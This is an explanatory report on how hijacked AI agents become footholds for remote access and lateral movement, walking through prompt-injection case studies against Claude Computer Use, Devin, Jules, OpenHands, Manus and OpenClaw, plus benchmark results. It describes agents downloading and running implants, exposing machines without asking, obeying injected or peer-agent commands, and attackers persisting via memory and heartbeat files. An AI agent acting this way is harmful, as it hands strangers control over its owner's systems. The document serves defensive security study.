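# Compromised AI Agents as Footholds for Further Attack: Remote Access, Home Networks and Lateral Movement

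## How a hijacked agent becomes a way into other systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages, change files and use its owner's accounts. Most agents read material that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming email and shared documents. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, and the agent may carry them out as if its user had typed them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can give the attacker a foothold, which is an initial point of access to the victim's systems. From there the attacker may be able to keep remote access, reach other devices in the house or get into an employer's systems.

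The idea of using a hijacked agent to get into other systems predates most of the agents now at risk. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), with demonstrations against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. They already listed remote control of the model, compromise that lasts across sessions, and self-spreading worms among the possible results. The main change since then is that owners let their agents do more things.

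A hijacked agent uses the victim's computer, accounts and model, so the attacker may need to supply only text. Attackers also run their own AI agents to look for flaws or write malicious code, but in those attacks the victim may not have any AI.

### One stream of text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just fetched as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It uses the whole sequence to compute a likely next token. The surrounding software inserts markers to show who supplied each part, but these markers are also tokens. Training teaches the model to give them weight, and nothing outside the model ensures that it does.

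In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database engine cannot run the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes the usual workarounds (delimiters, role labels and written warnings) as useful but not a hard security boundary.

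*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on what goes wrong inside the model. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which source the model assigns to a passage. They trained them on identical web text wrapped in different markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took 200 real conversations and put the user's words inside the markers reserved for tool output, which is where a web page would arrive. Text that sounded like a user still registered as a user, with scores between 76% and 88% across four models, when the score should have dropped to about zero if the markers governed the result. In another test, of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the injections that scored least like user text succeeded 2% of the time,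 while those that scored most like it succeeded 70% of the time.

The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. In a separate agent test, a plain fake user command worked only 0–2% of the time on every model except one, where it worked 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models memorising attack patterns, since text imitating the model's own reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. A good score against known injections is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep rewriting the text.

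Their diagnosis offers more hope of a fix than David C's. If training produced the faulty internal picture, different training might produce a better one. The 2026 survey also lists several research directions, including blocks of data that cannot issue instructions and outside policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. Until such a defence proves reliable, David C's practical advice to treat injection as a risk that remains after every filter, and to design for it, seems right.

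### Tools and the confused deputy

A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act on the instruction, because the software around the model carries out requests in the model's output, such as running a command or sending an email. According to David C, the worst case is whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. This rule is useful because an owner can list an agent's tools much more easily than predict which attacks will work on its model.

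A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the name in an account of a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the bills. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep the authority it got from each separate.

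Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to each request, so that the compiler would open the user's file with the user's permission and the statistics file with its own. This works because a compiler can keep track of which file name came from the user. A language model can't do this reliably once text from both parties it serves enters the same stream. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

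The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a hypothetical attack in their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent took these actions under its own name.

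### How deep the control goes

"Hijacked" can mean quite different things, and the owner's clean-up job depends on which one applies.

The shallowest compromise misleads the agent for one session. The hidden instructions sit in the model's context, the text it is working from, and disappear when the session closes. That may be all an attacker needs, since an agent can email out a folder in seconds. To do anything more after that session, the attacker has to get the agent to read the instructions again.

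An attacker gains more lasting control by changing something the agent loads every time: its saved memory, standing instructions, settings, or a skill (an add-on package of instructions and code). *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of persistence, the security term for control that outlasts the session. Instructions in an old email return only when a search retrieves that email, while instructions in the agent's memory take effect in every later conversation. In both cases, the attacker still acts through the agent and has only the agent's tools.

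An attacker who alters an AI agent's memory can, in effect, control it remotely. In an October 2024 demonstration that Nassi and colleagues catalogue, planted memories made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Such a channel is called command and control, or C2. The attack needed no malicious program on the user's computer, so a virus scanner there would have had nothing to detect.

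An implant, the deepest of the three, is conventional remote-control malware on the host, the computer that runs the agent. To install one, an attacker needs remote code execution, the ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. An agent with command-line access can provide it. Once the implant is installed, the attacker no longer needs the language model, and deleting the agent or wiping its memory does not remove the implant. Nassi and colleagues describe demonstrations in which the agent was used only to install the malware.

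However, how deeply an attacker compromises a system doesn't reliably predict the damage. Misleading an agent that can pay invoices, even for one session, may do more damage than installing an implant on an empty test machine.

### Why blocking incoming connections does little

The devices behind a home router typically share one public address. The router drops unsolicited connections from the internet because it has no record of which device should receive them. Company firewalls usually block such connections by policy. Both generally allow outgoing connections and the replies to them, which devices need to load web pages.

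Agents depend on outgoing connections. They fetch pages, collect mail and, unless the model runs locally, call the model provider's servers. An attacker's hidden text arrives in the reply to the agent's own request, so the firewall normally lets it through. Implants also commonly rely on outgoing connections, with the malware connecting to the attacker's server and receiving commands over that connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to approved destinations is a much more serious obstacle to attackers, but home routers seldom come set up that way, and the approved list may well include a site where anyone can post, such as GitHub in the ChatGPT demonstration.

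A device "inside the network" is on the near side of this barrier and can contact other devices there directly. In a house, it might reach a printer, a storage drive and the router's own settings page. In a company, it might reach file servers and internal databases. Many such systems have looser access checks for connections from inside the network than for those from outside. Discussing the breach of the federal Office of Personnel Management, NIST, the US standards institute, notes that conventional perimeter security assumes the inside is safe, and so has no control that would stop an intruder from moving around there. Even within a single computer, programs can connect to each other through an address called localhost, often without a password.

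What a hijacked agent can reach therefore depends heavily on where it runs. An agent on a laptop at home is inside the home network, while one in a vendor's data centre normally is not, even if its owner uses it from home. Such an agent can reach the house only through a service already connected to it, such as the account that controls the heating.

### Ways of reaching further

Lateral movement is the standard term for moving from the first compromised system to others. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines it as entering and controlling remote systems on a network. An attacker can use a hijacked agent to do something like this in three ways, which need different defences.

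Through an implant or an agent that can run commands, the attacker can use the host's network connections to try to break into any device the host can contact. The attacker can get in only if that device has an unpatched flaw, a guessable password or no password.

Stored credentials often give an attacker an easier way into other systems. A computer in regular use tends to hold saved passwords, login keys, access tokens and the browser cookies that keep its user signed in. An attacker who copies them can log in elsewhere as that user, often from a different computer. Cleaning the original computer does not cancel the copied keys. MITRE notes that a stolen session cookie gets around some multi-factor checks, because the user has already passed them. Agents also have their own keys and tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that organisations may leave these unchanged for long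 periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

The remaining way is through the agent's own authorised connections. The agent is already signed in to the mailbox, the customer database or the cloud account, and the injected text directs it to use them, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or open a new network path. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) argues that this is a third class of lateral movement rather than ordinary credential abuse. It needs no implant, and misleading the agent in one session can be enough. It is also hard to spot because the agent uses its expected account and permissions. But the attacker can do only what the agent's connections allow, and the owner can end the attack by cutting them off.

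### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often describe a malware campaign as a "kill chain", a series of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. Nassi and colleagues applied the idea to language models in January 2026. They use the word promptware for prompts built to behave like malware, which work through an application's language model and its permissions. An early version of their paper had five stages, with C2 filed under persistence. The current one has seven, in this order:

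| Stage | What happens | When an attack can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Malicious text enters the model's context | Never |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training ("jailbreaking") | The model would do as asked anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model list the files, tools and services within reach | The attacker planned for a known application |
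| Persistence | Instructions lodge in memory or stored data | One session is enough, and the attacker does not want C2 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders | The attacker fixed the orders in advance |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users, applications or devices | The first agent can already reach the target |
| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud, physical effects or remote code execution | Never, if the attack is to achieve anything |

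Nassi and colleagues call reconnaissance and C2 optional. They also say that C2 requires persistence and an application that fetches untrusted data from the internet. This is true of C2 that runs through prompts, but an implant brings its own persistence and channel, and a single session in which the agent is misled may be enough to install it. They allow for this by treating remote code execution as the possible start of a second, conventional kill chain. In the worst attacks, then, the conventional intrusion may begin at the last row of the table.

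*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a Lawfare essay by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), uses "lateral movement" more broadly than MITRE does. It applies the term to a demonstration in which a calendar invitation made Google's assistant open the Zoom video application. The attack moved from one application to another but did not reach a second computer. None of the 36 incidents and studies in their longer paper of the same name covers all seven stages of the kill chain, so the stages should not be read as a checklist of what usually happens.

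### From a shared document to a second machine

An invented example shows how many things have to go wrong for such an attack to succeed. A bookkeeper has an agent on her office laptop that can open shared documents and run commands. Someone posing as a client shares a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions, and she asks the agent to summarise it.

The attack fails immediately if the model treats the hidden text as part of the spreadsheet or recognises it as an attack. If the model instead tries to download and start a program, the controls around it may still block or contain the attack. The agent may have to ask before running anything, and the bookkeeper may say no. It may be running in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which the program cannot touch the rest of the laptop. A limit on outgoing connections could block the download, or later keep the program from contacting the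 attacker.

Automatic checks are less dependable than they sound. In August 2026 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed a case from the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which the automatic approval system of Anthropic's Claude let a malware process start. Claude then detected the compromise, and the same system blocked the command that would have stopped it. (A reader objected that this was not classic prompt injection, as Claude had not followed any malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed.)

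Suppose the implant on the bookkeeper's laptop starts and connects to the attacker. The attacker still has access to only one machine. They search the laptop and find a key for the office file server, though they would have found nothing if the bookkeeper kept her keys elsewhere. The key might have expired or need a passphrase that the attacker lacks. The server might also refuse logins from laptops or require a second proof of identity, and an administrator might notice a login at an odd hour. If none of this stops the attacker, they gain access to the file server, even though it has never run an AI agent.

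## Coding and computer-use agents made to install remote-control software

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, which let its Claude model operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. Within days Johann Rehberger used a web page to make Claude install remote-control software, as he describes in *ZombAIs* on his blog Embrace The Red. He set up a server with Sliver, which security testers use to control computers remotely, generated a Linux program that would connect to the server, and put the program on a website. He then had Claude visit a page that contained his instructions.

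Rehberger's first attempts told Claude to fetch the program from the command line, and Claude flagged the address as untrusted. He then wrote one plain sentence calling the program a support tool and left Claude to download it with the browser. Claude clicked the link, searched the disk when it couldn't find the downloaded file, then changed the file's permissions and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's server, from which he could run commands on the machine. He coined "ZombAI" for a computer taken over in this way.

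Anthropic's documentation had already warned of the risk, as Willison pointed out at the time. Rehberger attacked his own test machine and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but gives little indication of how often it would have worked. Claude refused one way of downloading the program but accepted another that had the same result. By May 2025 Rehberger had a variant working against the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes this variant, which adapts an existing scam that uses a web page to trick people into running a malicious command on their own computers.

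### Three coding agents in 2025

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands to test the result. In August 2025 Rehberger published a month-long series on flaws in AI products, most of them coding tools, and several posts repeated the Claude attack on other companies' agents. These were all demonstrations using his own accounts and server. Some began with a GitHub issue, a bug report or request that strangers can usually post on a public project.

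| Agent | What it read | Tools it used | Where it ran | Outbound access | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use (Anthropic) | Web page | Browser and command line | Rehberger's test machine | Could reach his website and server | Had already documented the risk |
| OpenHands (All Hands AI) | Web page | Browser and command line | User's machine or vendor's cloud | No built-in limits | Acknowledged his March 2025 report after 17 days, then stopped replying |
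| Jules (Google) | GitHub issue | Command line | Google's cloud | Unrestricted | Received his report in May 2025; he records no fix |
| Devin (Cognition) | GitHub issue, then a web page | Browser and command line | Cognition's cloud | Unrestricted by default | Acknowledged his April 2025 report, then gave no answer for over 120 days |

According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, Rehberger attacked OpenHands with the page he had written for Claude, changing only the program it offered. The user asked OpenHands only to load the website.

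Jules asked users to approve a plan before it started work, but this step gave little protection. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* reports that the plan was approved automatically if the user did nothing for 20 seconds, a delay that later rose to 120. People use such an agent so that they can assign a task and do something else, and anyone who did so would have missed the chance to refuse. Jules also proposed a plan only at the start of a session and ran later tasks without asking.

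Rehberger paid $500 for a month of Devin. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a GitHub issue mentions a tool that might help with debugging and links to a site Rehberger controls. Devin follows the link, downloads the program there and tries to run it. The operating system refuses because the file lacks permission to run, so Devin grants the permission and tries again. A developer would want the same persistence from an agent fixing a genuine installation problem. Rehberger found that agents readily follow links, and that the attack became more reliable once Devin had left GitHub for his page.

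Jules and Devin ran in their vendors' clouds, outside the user's network, so an implant there would mainly have exposed the source code and any passwords or access keys on the machine. Connecting Devin to a company's private network would have removed that separation, and Rehberger advised Cognition to tell customers not to do it. OpenHands is more exposed when someone runs it on their own computer, although its setup guide calls for a sandbox.

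### Why the attacker installs an implant

Rehberger could have kept steering Devin through text. In his early attempts, Devin soon cancelled the remote-control program it had started, so he set his server to send commands as soon as the program connected. The program could then copy secrets and set up another way back in within milliseconds, before Devin closed it.

That workaround shows why most of these attacks end with the installation of conventional malware. An attacker working through the model has to get it to comply with each new order, and it may refuse, misinterpret the order or detect that something is wrong. An implant runs whatever command it receives. Packages such as Sliver already handle everything after the implant connects, so the attacker has little left to build. Researchers have installed implants in the same way through OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its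 owner's computer.

Once the remote-control software is installed, the model's behavior no longer matters, but ordinary security software can look for the program. Rehberger noted that Devin's machine had no such security software, and customers may have trouble adding their own to a computer that the agent's vendor manages.

Another attack on Devin gave Rehberger access without any malware. Devin has a built-in tool that publishes a program on its machine at a public web address, so that users can test websites under development. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a web page makes Devin start a server that shares the machine's files, publish that server with the tool and leak the address to the attacker. Devin refused when one page contained all the instructions, but complied when Rehberger split them between two pages. It did not ask the user before opening the machine to the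 internet. Rehberger included this attack in his April report to Cognition and again heard nothing about a fix.

The agent Manus, from the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect, had a similar tool. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* demonstrates an attack that exposed the code editor on Manus's machine to the internet and leaked its password. Both vendors had built a way for outsiders to connect to the agent's machine and let the model open it. This kind of access probably doesn't last as long as a well-hidden implant, since it ends when the vendor closes the public address.

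### How many models ran the malware

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the same test in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, which allows a comparison between models that Rehberger's demonstrations don't. They built simple agents around the models and gave them a command-line tool on a Linux virtual machine, with an ordinary user's permissions. The malware used in the test opened a connection to a second virtual machine, which served as the attacker's computer.

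The malicious text reached the models by three routes. In the direct route, it arrived as the user's message. In the document route, an innocent user asked a question and the agent looked up the answer in a document that contained hidden instructions. In the peer route, an agent without command-line access read such a document and passed the malicious command to an agent that had access.

For each route, the researchers wrote six versions of the attack and tried each up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if the malware ran even once. The last column below is a stricter measure of the attack's success because it counts each combination of model and version separately, using Lupinacci and colleagues' detailed results.

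| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Model-and-version combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

An earlier version of the paper tested 17 models and reported much lower figures of 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%. The current protocol allows up to 18 attempts per model on each route, which probably explains much of the rise. The higher figures are a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but not of the chance that a single poisoned document will work.

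The document route is the closest to a real indirect injection. Users usually still got a correct answer while the malware started in the background. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted all six versions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus count as vulnerable, but each ran the malware for only one version, whereas GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran it for all six. In the direct route, five models identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

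The other models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, four models from the French company Mistral, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and a variant of DeepSeek-R1. The versions date from November 2024 to July 2025 and are now several generations old.

#### Requests from another agent

The peer route made the most difference to models that had resisted the document. Out of six versions, the number that succeeded rose from one to five for Claude 4 Opus and from none to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results changed little for models that were already easy to attack, such as Mistral Large, which went from six to five.

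Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, perhaps because safety training has concentrated on conversations with humans. They also suggest that a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out two simpler ones. The second agent's standing instructions said that other agents would ask it to carry out operations, so running commands for them was its job. It also received only the bare command, without the pressure and odd wording that might have given the attack away. A fairer test of trust would send the same bare command to the same agent and vary only whether it appeared to come from a person or another agent.

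Whichever explanation is right, the practical danger for someone building a system of several agents is much the same. An agent that reads untrusted documents can pass an attacker's order to another agent that runs commands, leaving out the context that made the order suspicious. The first agent can therefore be dangerous even if it has no command line and looks safe on its own.

Lupinacci and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with restricted tools. They replaced the open command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. All three models could still run the malware by the direct and document routes, because they put the attacker's command into the tool's input and the tool did not check it. The peer route failed because the second agent took only the network address it needed. The peer route worked again with a file-search tool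 that had a built-in option for launching other programs. Narrow tools can therefore help if their own code enforces the limit.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The closest later evidence on how agents treat their peers is *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave groups of agents in a shared environment a task they could not complete by permitted means. The agents typically checked one another's claims before acting on them. This is some reason to doubt that the 100% figure still holds, but the study did not involve malware, and an agent that checks a peer's claims may still obey its commands.

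### Flaws in the products themselves

The agents that Lupinacci and colleagues built had almost no protection besides the model itself. Commercial coding agents usually have more, such as approval requests and limits on which files the agent can access. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined those controls in eight widely used coding agents. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, studied the available source code and reverse-engineered some of the rest.

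They found 15 security issues, and by combining them they could run any command on the user's machine in five of the eight agents. In four, they could also steal files from anywhere on the machine. Both attacks worked with default settings and without user approval. Some of the issues were weak policies, such as letting the agent work on files outside the project folder, and others were programming mistakes.

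All eight agents loaded rule files, which contain standing instructions, from the project folder, and seven did so without telling the user. An attacker who can place a file there can therefore give the model instructions with nearly the developer's authority. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a wholly malicious project folder is a strong assumption, because opening one was already risky before AI agents existed. They also consider weaker attackers who control only a web page or one file in an otherwise legitimate project, and every agent had at least one weakness that such an attacker could exploit.

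Lee and colleagues withheld the products' names while the vendors dealt with the reports, so a user can't tell from the paper whether a particular agent was among the five. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) names the assistants it tested, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attacks using 314 poisoned rule files succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. The researchers recorded the commands the assistants actually ran, which included searches of the disk for cloud credentials and login keys.

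### Cases from 2026

BlackBox AI's coding agent, which works inside the editor Visual Studio Code, had been installed more than 4.7 million times. A researcher at the German security firm ERNW attacked it in November 2025 and found that the same attacks still worked in March 2026, according to Insinuator's *BlackBoxAI*. The agent ran on the user's own machine, which was a virtual machine in the demonstration. The researcher put instructions in an image, and the agent read them, downloaded a program with its browser tool and started it from the command line. The program connected to a server on the researcher's test network, so the demonstration did not test whether a company's limits on outgoing traffic would have blocked the connection.

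The agent followed the instructions in the image, although it had resisted the researcher's ordinary attempts to manipulate it through the chat window. It was also reluctant to run commands that needed administrator rights, and most attempts to get those rights failed. The researcher then wrote a fake error message criticising the agent for not using its tools. The agent apologised, ran the command and kept retrying until the malware started with full control of the machine. An attacker would still need the user to have entered the administrator password, for example for a legitimate command shortly before. The firm tried to contact the vendor through three email addresses and its X account. The vendor answered once on X with another address, but the firm got no reply from that address.

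Attacking Anthropic's Claude Code took a subtler approach. In June, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) published a demonstration, *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, for 0din, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems. A developer asks Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running on their computer. The project stops with an ordinary error message that names a setup step, and Claude Code runs that step. The setup script fetches text from an internet record that the attacker controls and executes it, which gives the attacker a command line with the developer's permissions.

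The project folder contained no malware, so a scan of its files would have found little. Claude Code never saw the text that opened the connection. The attack needed outgoing access to look up the record and reach the attacker's server, and nothing in the demonstration blocked either. Hall and Engelbrecht report no response from Anthropic, give no success rate and don't say which Claude model they used.

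In Rehberger's 2024 attack, a web page asked for a download that the user never requested. By 2026 several agents were refusing such crude requests. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Google's Gemini CLI and an agent called Continue all refused to download a script from the internet and run it. Cursor and Cline complied unless the web address was obviously suspicious. The 0din attack avoids such refusals because the script is already in the project and running it is part of the task the user assigned.

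Two other studies help explain why that is hard to fix. *ClawSafety* (2026) found that when a tampered script replaced one already in its workspace, Claude Sonnet ran it without inspecting it again. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) points out that agents are supposed to follow a project's documentation and would be much less useful if they distrusted it. It suggests giving documentation from downloaded projects less authority than the user's instructions. This seems sensible, but when a user asks an agent to follow the setup guide, the guide's steps gain the authority of the user's instructions.

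In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this mode would become the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans from 14 August, and in October it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps. The change addresses a real weakness, because people who face constant approval requests tend to stop reading them, but an attacker may now need to deceive only software.

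AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) demonstrated an attack on this arrangement in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Files planted in a copy of an open-source library led the agents to run a malicious program while checking the library for security problems. The attack was designed for Claude and worked with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It then worked unchanged with GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researchers did not try to break out of a sandbox. Rehberger's attack on auto mode that August, with Claude Opus 5, reportedly worked 60–80% of the time, but Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the samples were small, with three successes in five runs for the main version.

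Larger tests suggest that the better models had become harder to hijack, but not by enough to rely on. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 followed 9.5% of indirect injections, compared with 56.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. In simulated legal work, Claude was much more likely to follow a malicious instruction if it looked like a routine step. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) tried 30 injections hidden in emails, files and web pages. Seven succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 and five against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of the users' genuine tasks, compared with 70% for Codex, so it may have followed fewer injections partly because it got less done.

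These rates can't be compared directly with those of Lupinacci and colleagues, who tested only malware and counted a model as vulnerable after a single success in many attempts. An attacker who can plant text in many places also gets many attempts. Four independent attempts at the rate *AutoRedClaw* found for Claude Code, about one in six, would succeed at least once roughly half the time.

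## OpenClaw: a personal assistant given a hidden second master

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that keeps running after it finishes a task, whereas a coding agent usually stops. Its owner installs it on their computer, connects it to a language model and sends it requests from a chat application such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. It can manage a calendar, browse the web, handle email and run commands. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, it became Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a new name, and then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early February, more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub.

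A program called the gateway runs constantly in the background. It receives chat messages, assembles the text for the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw typically has the same rights on the computer as its owner, and that its main session runs outside any sandbox by default. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw keeps login tokens and the keys to online services in unencrypted files in the owner's home folder. Anyone who controls the agent can therefore do roughly what the owner can do at the keyboard.

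### The identity file and the heartbeat

OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md describes the assistant's identity, tone and limits, AGENTS.md contains operating rules, and MEMORY.md stores what the assistant has learned. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the software puts SOUL.md into the model's context before a turn begins. OpenClaw advises owners to use SOUL.md only for voice and style, but an order placed there also reaches the model.

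The agent can also edit these files, which is how it adapts to its owner. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", addressed to the agent, and a request to tell the user about any change, but nothing in the template enforces that request.

OpenClaw can also act without a message from its owner. Its gateway calls the model at regular intervals for a "heartbeat", by default every 30 minutes according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). The model reads a file called HEARTBEAT.md and carries out any tasks in it, such as checking for urgent email. If the file is empty, OpenClaw skips the call, according to its *HEARTBEAT.md template*.

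Background runs can affect later conversations even without an attack. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested the version of 24 January 2026, in which heartbeats shared the owner's main session by default. Misinformation the agent read on a social site during a heartbeat could enter its memory and influence its actions in other sessions. A later update removed routine heartbeat exchanges from the session record.

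### From a document to an implant

In February 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated how an attacker could take over an OpenClaw assistant and keep control of it. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an employee who installs OpenClaw on a Windows workstation, with a model such as GPT-5.2, and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts. Each step of the attack relied on something OpenClaw was designed to do, so it used no software flaw. Zenity withheld the text of the prompt injection.

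The attack began with a document that had ordinary business text at the top and hidden instructions further down. The agent read it while doing a task for the employee. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to follow a link or approve anything, although the agent still has to process the document. At this stage the attacker could influence only that one session and couldn't see the result.

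The hidden instructions made the agent add a Telegram bot, which the attacker had already created, as a new chat channel. The injected text supplied the bot's access token and put the attacker's account on the list of approved senders. A message then confirmed to the attacker that the connection worked. They could now talk to the agent as its owner does, and see the result of one order before giving the next. In the demonstration, they had the agent list the files on the desktop. They also had it find files, send copies to their own server and delete the originals. The attack no longer involved the company's Slack and Google accounts, so the administrators of those accounts had nothing to notice.

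An owner looking through OpenClaw's settings might still find the Telegram channel and delete it, so Zenity used the channel to set up another form of control. It told the agent to create a Windows scheduled task that wrote the attacker's text into SOUL.md every two minutes. The text directed the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address the attacker controlled.

Deleting the Telegram channel now has little effect, because the agent still collects orders from the web address. If the owner finds and removes the strange passage in SOUL.md, the scheduled task puts it back within two minutes. Restarting OpenClaw doesn't stop the task, because Windows runs it. The attacker does lose some speed, because SOUL.md has an effect only when the model runs, so new orders have to wait for the owner's next message or a scheduled run.

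Finally, Zenity had the agent download and start a Sliver implant, the same kind of program that Rehberger had installed through Claude Computer Use. Zenity then used the implant to browse the workstation's files and leak data, without needing the model to follow any more instructions.

Zenity does not describe a clean-up, but the way each stage works implies what the owner would have to do.

| Stage | What it gives the attacker | What ends it |
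|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a document | Influence over one session | The session closes and the agent does not reread the document |
| Telegram channel | A live conversation with the agent | The owner deletes the channel |
| Altered SOUL.md | Orders that the agent collects whenever it runs | The owner restores the file, after deleting the scheduled task |
| Scheduled task | Automatic repair of the altered file | The owner deletes the task in Windows |
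| Sliver implant | Control of the workstation without the agent | The owner removes the malware or reinstalls the system |

The demonstration ended on that one workstation. Zenity names lateral movement, the theft of more credentials and ransomware as possible next steps, but shows none of them. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* reported that attackers "can move laterally through the company network" from there. That is a reasonable expectation for an implant on an office computer, but a second machine would have had its own passwords and defences.

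Zenity also gives no success rate. It says that using a different model would not materially change the outcome, but it reports no comparison. Later tests on OpenClaw found large differences between models, so this claim is probably too strong.

### Orders in the heartbeat file

On 3 February another security company, HiddenLayer, published an attack that used OpenClaw's timer. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, put hidden instructions on a web page and asked the agent to summarize it. The instructions copied a marker that OpenClaw used for the model's private reasoning, so that the model would mistake the attacker's words for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues measured the same kind of confusion in their role experiments.

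The agent downloaded a script and ran it without asking for approval. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md for the agent to check the attacker's server for new tasks at each heartbeat and carry them out. McCauley and colleagues also made a greeting from the user trigger the check, so that they didn't have to wait half an hour during the demonstration. They then used this setup to collect the keys and tokens that OpenClaw stored in plain text.

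HiddenLayer could run commands on the computer from the first step. McCauley and colleagues point out that they could have carried out any malicious action immediately. That would include installing an implant. They used the heartbeat file to show that altered text could keep an attacker in control across sessions.

The heartbeat method is simpler than Zenity's because OpenClaw already wakes the agent regularly. It is also slower, since the agent can take up to 30 minutes to act on an order, and easier to undo. HEARTBEAT.md is often short or empty, so an owner who opened it would probably notice the extra lines, and the demonstration included nothing to restore them if they were deleted. But owners have little reason to open the file, because its purpose is to let the assistant work unattended.

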